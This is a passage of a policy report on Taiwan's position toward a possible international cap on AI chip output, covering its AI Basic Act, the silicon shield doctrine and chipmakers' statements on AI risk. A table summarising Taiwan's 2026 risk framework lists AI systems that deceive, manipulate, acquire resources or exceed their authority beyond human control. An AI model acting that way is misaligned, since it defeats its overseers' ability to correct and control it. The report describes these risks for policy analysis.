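Two of the December projects concern hardware. ASML and Mistral plan to build computing capacity in Europe for frontier models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens are exploring a large chip design centre, possibly in Veldhoven, where ASML is based. The participants hope the designs will eventually lead to new factories but named no site or capacity for one, Libnanews' *IA industrielle* reported. The leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Finland and Sweden were among the signatories of the summit's declaration.

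The French presidency expects the eight companies' projects to add as much as 150 billion euros a year to Europe's economy between 2030 and 2035. That figure assumes the projects succeed, and the declaration does not break it down by company. The summit also included about 30 projects from 80 other companies, worth a little over 3 billion euros altogether.

As written, the November and December commitments are compatible. The Paris Call's signatories ask developers to test models and be able to shut them down, and a company can do both in a larger data centre. They also want advanced AI to be "widely available to all". Macron linked the two aims the day before the December summit, writing that people would not adopt AI on a large scale without trust (Enikos (2026)). Mistral and Finland take part in both initiatives, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, attended the December summit.

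Regulation causes more strain. In Paris the companies asked for lighter European rules instead of subsidies, whereas the Paris Call's signatories had promised strict compliance with safety standards. Governments can meet this request and keep the promise if they remove duplicate paperwork, but the Dutch signature on the Paris Call would mean little if they weakened the duties on models with systemic risk.

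A cap on chip output would conflict much more directly with the December plans. Jetten has endorsed building computing capacity and designing more chips in Europe, and he could hardly support a general ceiling without abandoning part of that programme or winning an exemption for it. Negotiators would also have to decide how to divide the permitted chips. The MPs who questioned Aerdts cited an estimate that Europe had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 80 percent. She said the estimate dated from June 2025 and she had no newer figures, but she agreed that Europe was behind. A cap based on existing capacity would make that gap permanent, so the Dutch, like the Japanese, would care a great deal about how the chips were divided.

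## Taiwan: outside the summits, with an AI law of its own

Taiwan makes almost all of the leading AI accelerators, so a cap on chip output would require more of it than of the other three governments. It has signed none of the international declarations on AI risk. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, has no rules on the most capable models or on computing power.

### Why Taiwan has signed nothing

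The government in Taipei lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing in 1971, and only about a dozen states now recognise it. None of the four countries that have hosted AI summits (the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India) does so. Of the 90 countries that India's Ministry of External Affairs lists as endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, only Guatemala and Paraguay have diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

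China objects when other governments treat Taiwan as a state, so a host that wants China to attend has a strong reason not to invite Taiwan. Britain wanted China at Bletchley, and Rishi Sunak argued beforehand that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. China later signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi.

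China's presence can't fully explain Taiwan's absence, though, because Taiwan is also missing from the two Seoul texts and the two from autumn 2026, none of which Beijing signed. The signatories acted as states, and most of them avoid dealing with Taipei as a state. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI addressed some of its demands to UN member states, which do not include Taiwan.

No Taiwanese official or researcher is known to have attended the four summits in another capacity, and Taipei is not known to have complained about its exclusion. Neither point is well established, because the only search was an English-language one for Taipei's reaction to Bletchley. It found nothing, and it did not cover attendance lists or the later summits.

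Taiwanese officials do attend private conferences with similar names. Lin Yi-jing, then deputy digital minister and now minister, spoke at the "International AI Summit" in Brussels in December 2024, according to a trip report by 林, 張 and colleagues (2025), *數位發展部出席「2024國際人工智慧峰會」*. Forum Europe, a company that runs policy events, organised it. An official from Taiwan's science council went to a similar event in Amsterdam the following October, described in 王 (2025), *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*. Both went partly to learn how others govern AI, and neither event produced a text for governments to sign.

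### Where Taiwan does have a seat

Taiwan can join bodies that admit economies as well as states. It belongs to APEC as Chinese Taipei, to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and to the Asian Development Bank as "Taipei,China". By convention, its president does not attend APEC leaders' meetings and sends an envoy instead. Through APEC, Taiwan is part of the AI initiative that leaders adopted at Gyeongju in 2025.

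Taiwan has a looser connection to Pax Silica, the US-led grouping formed to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains. At the launch in December 2025, Taiwan was only a "guest contributor", along with the EU, Canada and the OECD, as Chen, Wu and Gorin reported in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said Washington had not wanted to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei, according to Focus Taiwan. He also asked for room to continue "sensitive conversations" bilaterally.

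Those talks produced a joint statement on 27 January 2026, in which the two sides agreed to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration". Taipei Times (2026) reported that Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin represented Taiwan at the meeting. But Taiwan did not sign the declaration itself. When the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined in June, Focus Taiwan still described Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant", represented by Deputy Digital Minister Isabel Hou. Japan and South Korea had already signed, so Taiwan is the only one of the four that has not.

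The principles Taiwan endorsed have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Pax Silica's members want secure, market-oriented supply chains among trusted partners and less dependence on China. They also want fewer bottlenecks in AI supply, but a cap on chip output would deliberately create one.

### What the AI Basic Act contains

The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The Act's official text has only 20 articles, nearly all of them addressed to the government. Officials must promote AI while following seven principles, which also appear in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' English summary, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*:

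- AI should serve society and the environment, with training for people it might leave behind.
- People should be able to oversee it.
- Personal data needs protection, and nobody should collect more of it than necessary.
- Systems should be robust and able to withstand attacks.
- AI output should carry suitable labels or disclosures, so that people can judge the risks.
- Systems should avoid bias as far as possible and not discriminate against particular groups.
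- Those responsible should answer for AI within their own organisations and to society.

Three bodies share most of the work. The National Science and Technology Council is the lead authority. A committee under the premier sets national strategy and meets at least once a year, as well as in emergencies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs writes a framework for classifying risks, which the ministries responsible for particular industries use to make their own rules.

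Article 16 is the Act's strongest provision. If an AI application endangers lives, national security or certain other interests, the responsible ministry must restrict or ban it in accordance with the law. The Act sets out no procedure or penalties, so in practice a ministry would need powers from another statute. *AI Watch*, a tracker from the law firm White & Case, concludes that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector.

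The Act also favours development. Under Article 11, when other regulations conflict with the Act, officials should interpret them in favour of new technology and services, as long as they respect the seven principles. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk AI, but exempts research and development until developers test a system in real conditions or offer it to users. The Act has no compute threshold or separate category for frontier models. South Korea's law has both, though they apply to few companies.

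### The 2026 risk framework

When parliament passed the Act, it also asked for assessments of AI's effects on human rights, children and gender within three months. The human rights assessment was a preliminary survey, in which officials left specific measures to the ministries. In May, Premier Cho Jung-tai gave agencies until July to assess the risks of their own AI use and ministries until January 2028 to write rules for their industries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026).

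The digital ministry published its *AI Risk Classification Framework* (2026) on 7 July. Tseng pointed out in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that this was the second day of a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The ministry lists 20 types of risk, including several that worry supporters of a slowdown.

| Risk | How the ministry describes it | One of its examples of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
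| AI departs from human intentions | A badly set goal leads to behaviour that is hard to correct | Systematic violations of personal dignity |
| Dangerous capabilities | A system can deceive, manipulate, acquire resources or develop new abilities by itself | Paralysis of the country's financial clearing system |
| Use in cyberattacks | People without technical training can launch attacks | Paralysis of government, military or communications networks |
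| Agents exceed their authority | Agents drift from their instructions or set each other off, too fast for people to intervene | An agent gets into government or infrastructure systems |
| Competition between companies or countries | Developers rush out systems before testing them fully | Technology supply is cut off because a few suppliers control it |

The ministry warns of large-scale damage if dangerous AI capabilities escape control, and its account of them is about as frank as the passage on loss of control that ministers signed in Seoul. Taiwan was absent from the summits and did not belong to the group that agreed the Seoul text, but the ministry's warning suggests that Taiwanese officials are aware of the problem.

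The framework requires little of companies, however. Tseng and Cheng, in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, describe it as a common guideline for the ministries that regulate each industry. A ministry follows four steps:

1. It lists the ways its industry uses AI or plans to.
2. It checks each use against the 20 risks.
3. It judges whether the use could cause serious harm, ignoring any safeguards already in place.
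4. It decides whether existing rules are enough and, if not, what to add.

The third step is fairly strict, because a company cannot avoid the high-risk label by promising to be careful. At the fourth step, a ministry can choose anything from industry guidelines to advance approval, outside audits or a ban. But it must consider what society would lose by not adopting AI, and the digital ministry warns against excessive regulation that would hold back innovation.

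Supporters of tighter rules on frontier AI would see a larger gap in how ministries divide the work. A health regulator can examine a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator a trading agent, but a general-purpose model still in training belongs to no industry. Members of Japan's working group made much the same complaint about Japanese law. The framework also excludes military AI.

This process would not lead a ministry to examine TSMC's output, because officials assess uses of AI, and making an accelerator for an American customer is not one. When they discuss computing power, their concern is that it is concentrated in a few hands, leaving small firms, universities and rural communities without enough. Governments could ease that shortage by distributing chips differently, but a cap that made chips scarcer would probably make it worse.

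On the five-step scale of commitments, Taiwan has acknowledged the risks and is encouraging voluntary standards. It could reach the third step, legal duties for developers, if ministries write strict rules by 2028. Those duties would probably depend on how people use a model rather than on how much computation went into training it.

### What Taiwan's leaders have said

President Lai Ching-te talks about AI mostly as an economic opportunity. In January 2026 he set a goal of training 500,000 AI professionals by 2040, backed by an NT$100 billion venture fund, according to Taipei Times' *President Lai unveils AI goals, plans* (2026). In a June television interview, summarised in Taipei Times' *President outlines national tech plans* (2026), he said he hoped Taiwan would become a global centre for technology investment.

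His speech at the Computex trade fair on 2 June was more directly relevant to a cap. According to LatestLY's *Taiwan Indispensable to Global AI Development, Says President Lai* (2026), he promised enough water, land and skilled workers to meet fast-growing demand for computing capacity and semiconductors, and said the electricity supply would be sufficient through 2032. A government preparing to limit production would be unlikely to make that promise, although he spoke before the main calls for a slowdown.

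Premier Cho has said a little more about risk. NOWnews (2026) reported that at the strategy committee's first meeting on 23 June, he said governments had to take seriously cybersecurity, deepfake fraud, disinformation and even the question of whether AI could become conscious. He also promised to keep Taiwan ahead in hardware manufacturing. The committee approved the first national AI guidelines in principle, aiming to turn a country known for manufacturing into a model of using AI for good.

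Neither Lai nor Cho is known to have responded to the industry's calls to slow down. The search on Lai was a single English-language news query and did not cover Chinese-language news from August to November 2026, when the debate was at its height, so he may well have said something in those months.

Audrey Tang, who was digital minister until 2024, has come closest to giving a Taiwanese answer. In an interview with Japanese television on 21 September, Tang said that people must be able to verify what AI is doing, but "That doesn't mean everything needs to slow down" (SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026)). Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, and said that safe kinds such as translation should keep accelerating, while the computing power that would go into unknown territory should go to safe uses instead.

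Tang's proposal is stricter than it sounds, because someone would have to stop companies from using their chips for the riskiest work. But it would change what chips are used for without reducing how many TSMC makes, so it might appeal to a government that takes the danger seriously and doesn't want to shrink its main industry. Nobody in the current government is known to have adopted it.

A few days earlier, T.H. Tung, chairman of the Taiwanese electronics maker Pegatron, had compared the AI race to three sports cars speeding through city streets. He wanted risk controls rather than a halt to innovation, according to Liao (2026), *AI safety debate heats up*. His remarks show that the head of a prominent Taiwanese manufacturer can publicly express worry about the race, but they do not commit the government.

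### How to read a missing signature

A government's signature is evidence of its willingness only if willing governments are more likely to sign than unwilling ones. Taiwan could not have signed the summit declarations whatever it thought of them, so its absence is not evidence of whether it was willing. Japan's absence from the Paris Call is more informative, because Japan attended the meeting and chose not to sign.

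Only decisions that were open to Taiwan are evidence of its position. Its endorsement of Pax Silica is some evidence, since Taipei could have withheld it, but a government that depends on American support was unlikely to refuse. The lack of compute thresholds in the Basic Act doesn't necessarily mean that lawmakers opposed limits. Taiwan has no frontier developer, so they may have seen no one to regulate.

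The cabinet plans to put more than NT$130 billion, about $4 billion, into computing infrastructure, domestic AI models, applications and skills over four years, according to 聯合新聞網's *國家AI戰略委員會啟動 卓揆：四年投入逾1,300億元全面布局* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what TSMC earned in the second quarter of 2026, so the government could abandon the programme far more easily than it could limit TSMC. Still, the planned spending, Cho's promise on manufacturing and Lai's promise of resources all point towards more computing power. None of them shows how Taiwan would respond to a serious international proposal for a cap, because no such proposal is known to have been made to it.

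### Why a cap would need Taiwan's own consent

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Beijing would probably argue that its signature covered Taiwan, but Taipei rejects China's claim to sovereignty, and Chinese officials have no authority over TSMC's factories in Taiwan. An agreement between Washington and Beijing, like the one described in the MIRI draft, could set a limit on Taiwanese production, but the two governments could not consent to it on Taiwan's behalf.

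Taiwan could give that agreement without a formal seat, as it has done before. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member. Taiwan also could not join the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals but followed it anyway, partly because the protocol restricted trade with non-members. For chips, Taiwan could follow the simple model of the January statement on Pax Silica and endorse a text through a separate document with the United States.

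American pressure led Taiwan to close a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1988, and Washington might be able to force Taiwan to accept a cap in the same way. But a cap would need TSMC's cooperation every year, including honest production figures and access for inspectors, and Taipei would have little reason to help enforce a limit it had no part in setting.

The Basic Act covers uses of AI, not the manufacture of hardware, so a president could not use it to order TSMC to make fewer chips. The government would probably need a new law, and Lai's party lacks a majority in the Legislative Yuan.

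## Taiwan's chip dominance as a security guarantee

Taiwan's government would have to consider defence as well as money in deciding whether to accept a cap on chip output. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips makes a Chinese attack less likely, an idea known as the silicon shield. If they are right, letting other countries limit TSMC's production might weaken Taiwan's protection against invasion.

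### From Craig Addison to President Lai

Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong who had edited a magazine about Asian electronics, set out the idea in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000). He pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. He thought a war would cut off much of the world's supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. His shield included computers as well as chips, and he listed the computer makers Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC. In an article shortly before his book on the subject came out, Addison (2001) called Taiwan's role "an effective means of defense against Chinese aggression".

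Taiwan's leaders later took up the phrase. In 2021, President Tsai Ing-wen wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the semiconductor industry was a "silicon shield" that let Taiwan protect itself and others when authoritarian governments tried to disrupt global supply chains. She did not claim that chips would prevent an invasion. Taiwan's Office of the President published the full text in *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy* (2021).

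Her successor, Lai Ching-te, is more careful with the phrase. He called the industry a "global asset" in a 2025 interview (Taiwan's Office of the President, *President Lai interviewed by The New York Times DealBook Summit*, 2025). Two months later, the news agency AFP asked him why the United States would defend Taiwan if it no longer needed Taiwanese semiconductors. Lai answered that American support predated the shield, citing the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law that governs American dealings with the island, and President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taipei (Taiwan's Office of the President, *President Lai interviewed by AFP*, 2026).

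Lai still wants the world to depend on Taiwan. In his June 2026 Computex speech, he said that as the world's need for AI grows, "so too does its need for a Taiwan ...", as quoted in Daily Maverick's *Taiwan president says keeping political status quo is key* (2026). He made the same argument in October, after the industry's calls to slow AI down, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026).

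### Two ways the shield might work

Hsieh (2019), writing in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*, describes two claims in Addison's work. One is that China would hurt its own economy by attacking Taiwan. The other is that countries that need Taiwanese chips would have to intervene.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause great economic turmoil on both sides, Taipei Times reported. That prospect deters China only while it can buy what Taiwan makes. Export controls that cut China off completely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading", according to an article in Taipei Times (2022).

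Addison's original article relied more on the second claim. When China test-fired missiles in the Taiwan Strait in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, which Addison took partly as a warning not to disrupt Taiwan's exports. He also compared Taiwan's hardware to Kuwait's oil, which he considered a main motive for the Gulf War. The 1996 case is weak evidence, because Washington had political reasons to send the carriers anyway. Such foreign help also depends on American and Japanese companies having no other supplier.

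Cooperating with Washington therefore both strengthens and weakens the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. Taiwan pleases its main protector when it restricts sales to China, but this reduces what Beijing would lose in a war. Helping TSMC build in Arizona also pleases Washington but gives the United States a second source of chips.

### Keeping the newest technology at home

Lai told DealBook that Taiwan had debated around 2000 whether to let advanced chipmaking move to China, and that it had been right to decide against it. The government now applies a milder version of that policy to friendly countries. Taiwanese law lets chipmakers produce abroad only with technology at least one generation behind what they use at home, Taipei Times reported in November 2024. J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, told legislators that TSMC therefore could not yet make 2-nanometre chips overseas.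 In March 2025, another minister confirmed that the rule covered TSMC's latest American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025).

Officials call this rule N-1, where N is the newest process. They have also considered N-2, a stricter version with a gap of two generations. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy science minister, said in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* that, for example, if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home, it could use only its 1.6-nanometre process abroad.

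It isn't always obvious which process is the newest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, TSMC expected two flagship processes from late 2026, one for consumer devices and another, A16, for power-hungry chips such as AI processors. If officials protected only one, TSMC could make the other overseas.

The government can also reject or cancel an investment abroad that threatens national security or economic development, but it has kept approving TSMC's. In July 2026, officials let the company put another $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary, according to CNA's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). This was their sixth approval and brought the total to $44 billion, about a sixth of the $265 billion that TSMC is investing in Arizona. UDN's *台積增資亞利桑那廠200億美元 經長：台灣產能仍第一* reported that officials review only the subsidiary's capital, and that TSMC may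 not need their approval for money it borrows overseas.

Ministers reassure the public by pointing to what stays in Taiwan. In the same article, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin said TSMC was planning or building 16 factories in Taiwan and that the United States could never match this. In September, Science Minister Wu Cheng-wen said the policy of keeping TSMC's research in Taiwan would "never change", according to SETN's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變* (2026). According to UDN, the science park administration announced in December that the cabinet had approved more land at Longtan, where equipment suppliers expect TSMC to build three factories for 1.4-nanometre and finer processes.

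### The even split and the trade deal

The United States has pressed for much more chip production on its own soil. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that Taiwan move half of its chipmaking capacity to the United States. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's lead trade negotiator, replied that her team had never promised an even split, "nor would we agree to such conditions". Asia Times, which quoted her, linked her refusal to the public's belief that chipmaking shields Taiwan.

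In January 2026, the two sides nevertheless agreed that Taiwan would invest more in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. Taiwanese companies committed at least $250 billion and the government offered credit guarantees of the same size, according to *2026 美台矽協議帶動 5000 億美元投資* (2026), an article on the little-known website Meishi Journal. The article counts the two together as a $500 billion deal, but a government pays on a guarantee only if a borrower fails to repay.

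Pressure continued after the agreement. AFP's interviewer told Lai in February that Lutnick wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain and production to the United States. In September, Lutnick said tariffs were coming for chip companies that did not manufacture in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese chip packaging company ASE, said of expanding abroad, "I don't think we have a choice".

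Taiwan has therefore defended its newest technology more firmly than its share of production. That could make a cap slightly easier to negotiate, because a cap limits volume. But Taipei has so far only allowed additional factories abroad while TSMC keeps expanding at home, and has not agreed to hold back a factory in Taiwan.

### Does the shield protect Taiwan?

Some critics of the doctrine support Taiwan. A columnist in Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth, arguing that Taiwan has been a semiconductor power for two decades at most, while the United States has wanted to keep the island out of Communist control since 1945. Lai conceded much of this in his answer to AFP. A supporter of the doctrine could reply that Washington has never firmly promised to fight for Taiwan, so another reason to do so might still matter.

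Other critics think the chips make an attack more likely. The Truman Project's *Why Taiwan Matters* suggests that China might see the industry as a "silicon prize", because capturing the factories intact would give China great influence over other economies. One proposed remedy, which SemiWiki calls the "Broken Nest" theory, is for Taiwan to destroy TSMC's factories if China attacks.

Liu's claim that the factories would be non-operable is a good answer to the fear of seizure, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineering support that an occupier would probably lose. But China could still gain from stopping production, since it has its own chip industry and American AI companies would lose their main supplier.

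Beijing might also accept the economic losses because it cares more about taking Taiwan. Supporters can answer that chip dominance could still help deter an invasion by adding to the other harms China would suffer in a war. China has not invaded since Taiwan became a chip power, but it did not invade in the decades before that either, so the history does not show whether chips have deterred it.

Analysts also disagree about whether the shield is getting weaker. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Stockholm-based institute ISDP, argues that production is increasingly moving abroad and that Taiwan must strengthen its defences to compensate. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* holds that Taiwan needs an AI partnership with the United States to strengthen the shield. *Taiwan's Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Policies in the Post-Pandemic Era* (Peng, 2026), a master's thesis from a Taiwanese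 university, argues that demand for AI supports the doctrine, while factories overseas weaken the cluster of companies at home.

Taiwan's "silicon shield" probably adds something to deterrence, but less than Taiwan's own forces and American military power do. Taiwanese voters and ministers believe in it, and that belief matters more than the shield's actual effect for predicting which limits on AI chips the government would accept.

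### How a cap could weaken the shield

Nobody appears to have published a study of how a cap on chip output would affect Taiwan's "silicon shield", so the effects have to be inferred from the doctrine. Lai gave AFP three conditions for Taiwan to remain indispensable: its research centres, the most advanced processes and "the largest production capacity". A cap would limit capacity directly, although Taiwan could still have more than anyone else. The MIRI draft's limits on chipmaking research would also threaten the other two.

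A cap would also cost Taiwan revenue. TSMC's sales rose 51 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and it expected 61 percent growth in the fourth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026) reported that Taiwan's leaders were uncomfortable even about restricting sales to China, because the chip industry had made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest.

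Less revenue could reduce defence funding, but this effect is easy to exaggerate. Lai's proposed special defence budget is $40 billion over eight years, or $5 billion a year. TSMC earned about $22 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so Taiwan could probably afford the budget if output merely stopped growing. In February, the main obstacle to the bill was opposition parties, which had blocked it ten times, rather than money.

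The loss of foreign interest in Taiwan might be more serious. In May, Nvidia announced plans to invest around $150 billion a year there, and it would have less reason to do so under a cap on AI chips. Governments that agreed to a cap would also have accepted that the world can manage with fewer AI chips, which would make losing Taiwan's supply seem less catastrophic. But other countries would still want to protect TSMC's supply of processors for phones and cars. China's potential losses would change even less, because American rules already restrict its access to the best AI chips.

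Foreign inspectors would pose a different risk, because they would learn how many usable chips each factory makes and which machines it depends on most. Chinese officials could use that information to catch up with TSMC or to plan an attack. Taiwan might tolerate inspection, as it does at its nuclear facilities, if it had some say over who came and what they saw.

Outsiders already have some control over sales of Taiwan's chips, and a cap would extend that control to production. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires foreign foundries to presume that many logic chips made with 16-nanometre or finer processes are export-controlled, unless an approved designer attests otherwise. TSMC reportedly held back several shipments while it checked them (The Vanguard USA, *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, 2026), but it has not confirmed this. Taipei also plans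 to align its own rules with the US rule on foreign-made products (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026).

### Why a cap might leave the shield intact

A cap on output does not by itself move production abroad, and it could slow the moves already under way. TSMC and its customers want factories in Arizona partly because demand is growing so fast, so they would have less reason to build more if total output could not grow.

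The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, the world now makes 100 units of AI chips a year, 90 of them in Taiwan.

| Hypothetical case | World output | Made in Taiwan | Share of supply lost if Taiwan's factories stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| No cap, and many new factories open abroad | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Cap at today's output, Taiwan keeps its share | 100 | 90 | 90% |
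| Cap at today's output, half reserved for the United States | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Whether Taiwan is safer with or without the cap depends partly on what other countries fear losing. If they care about the number of chips, Taiwan is safer without the cap, because they would lose 120 units in a war instead of 90. Taiwan is safer with the cap if they care about the share of their supply, since the cap keeps Taiwan's share at 90 percent. The share is probably the better guide, because without a cap the rest of the world would still make 80 units after losing Taiwan, nearly as many as the whole world makes today.

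A cap could strengthen this effect because it would make the present shortage of advanced chips permanent. Monitoring would also make stockpiling harder, so buyers would depend on each year's production. However, accelerators already in data centres would keep working for several years, giving buyers time to adjust after an attack.

Taipei has most reason to fear the outcome in the last row of the table. UDN reported that President Trump wants the United States to have half of the chip market before he leaves office. TSMC can build in Arizona without closing anything in Taiwan as long as output grows, but under a fixed cap, every additional chip made in Arizona would mean one fewer made elsewhere, most likely in Taiwan. American negotiators could use the cap to get the even split that Cheng refused.

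Taiwan's security would therefore depend heavily on how negotiators divided the permitted output and on who could change the total. A ceiling near current production, with a guaranteed Taiwanese share and inspectors approved by Taipei, would probably do little to weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. The MIRI draft includes none of those guarantees and would let Beijing block any increase in TSMC's allowance. The quota plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, with Taiwan administering its own share, would be safer for Taiwan.

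Lai could make some of this easier by acting on his statement to AFP that American support does not depend on chips. If he is right, Taiwan would risk little by making fewer of them. But acting on that belief would be a large gamble for a president, and Washington would probably have to promise more firmly to defend the island before Lai or any successor agreed to a cap.

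## What the leaders of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML say about AI risk

A government considering a cap on AI chips would soon hear from the companies whose output it would limit. The leaders of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML often talk about AI, but mostly about how to supply enough hardware for it. None is known to have supported the 2026 calls to slow AI down, or to have argued that the danger behind those calls is exaggerated.

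Executives who mention "AI risk" may be worried that demand for AI hardware will collapse and leave expensive factories idle. They may also mean export restrictions, such as the Dutch licensing rules that ASML has objected to, or the possibility that AI systems could do serious harm because someone misuses them or people lose control of them. These worries are easy to confuse in discussions of a slowdown. Amodei wants one because he thinks AI could be dangerous, while a chipmaker's investors would expect it to reduce orders.

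Most of the available statements come from three men: C.C. Wei of TSMC, Chey Tae-won of SK and Christophe Fouquet of ASML. The search did not cover four others who may have said more: TSMC's founder, Morris Chang; ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink; SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung; and the head of Samsung's chip division.

### TSMC: an answer about demand

Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, treats the shortage of AI chips as a problem to solve, while supporters of a cap on AI chips are interested in TSMC because it is a bottleneck. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," Wei said after the annual shareholders' meeting on 4 June 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

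*Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that soon after Amodei's essay in September, unnamed people in the chip industry predicted that demand for AI infrastructure would keep rising anyway. *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO* (Chen, 2026) reports that around the same time Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, discussed how reliable AI is for making decisions, which is a different question from whether people could lose control of it.

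TSMC gave its fullest response on 15 October, when it presented its third-quarter results. Chip shares were falling across Asia because investors worried about the calls to slow down and about how AI companies would pay for their data centres. TSMC said it had seen no sign of weakening demand and that supply would be even tighter in 2027, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. Wei said the company also checked how fast customers were building data centres and whether the United States had enough electricity to run them, according to UDN.

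Neither Wei nor the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, mentioned any danger from AI systems in their prepared remarks, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). Wei welcomed the spread of open-source models because they make AI easier to adopt and so create demand for advanced chips. The signatories of the Paris Call would soon treat such models partly as a safety problem.

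TSMC responded to the debate about slowing down AI, but chose to treat it as a question of demand. This doesn't show that Wei thinks AI is safe. Investors join an earnings call to hear about orders and profits, and he may have views on the danger that he saw no reason to share with them.

It is unclear whether that answer would hold if the AI companies did slow down. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, who told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers began to pace their spending. Liu's sources might not disagree, because they were predicting that buyers would keep spending.

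### Samsung: a safety framework for devices

Samsung is the only one of the four companies to have signed an international commitment on frontier AI. Its executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, told the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 that the company would take part in international efforts on AI (The Korea Times, 2024). The search did not cover his later statements.

Samsung agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. The commitment is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. Samsung did publish an *AI Safety Framework*, but it is only five pages long and covers "on-device AI", which runs on a phone or household appliance instead of in a data centre.

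The company says it checks and records its training data and tests each model before release. It uses public benchmarks to test for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and a red team (a group that attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses) looks for security threats. If testers find a problem, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one.

These are sensible precautions for a phone assistant, but Samsung omits the demanding parts of the Seoul commitments. It sets no threshold at which a model would become too dangerous, and it does not promise to stop developing a model whose risks it cannot reduce. Its framework also does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or systems that escape human control.

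METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, seems to have reached a similar view. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* places Samsung's document outside the main list of published policies, with a note that it concerns on-device AI. Naver, the other South Korean signatory, is on the main list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* analyses twelve frontier policies and does not include Samsung's.

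In *AI Ethics*, a web page updated in June 2026, Samsung says it met its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing the framework. Companies made that broader pledge the day after the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung does not mention on the page. Samsung does say there that it tests generative AI for misuse and dangerous information.

Samsung could argue that thresholds for catastrophic risk would not apply to it because it has no frontier model. That may well be true, but the company could have explained this briefly. Other signatories also fell short. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

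Samsung published a framework, but not the one it had promised. The promise would have been very easy to keep, so Samsung's signature is poor evidence of how it would treat a commitment to sell fewer memory chips.

### SK: a bubble, jobs and lazy thinking

Chey, who chairs SK Hynix's parent conglomerate, SK Group, talks about the drawbacks of AI more often than the other leaders do. There are no reports of him discussing loss of control.

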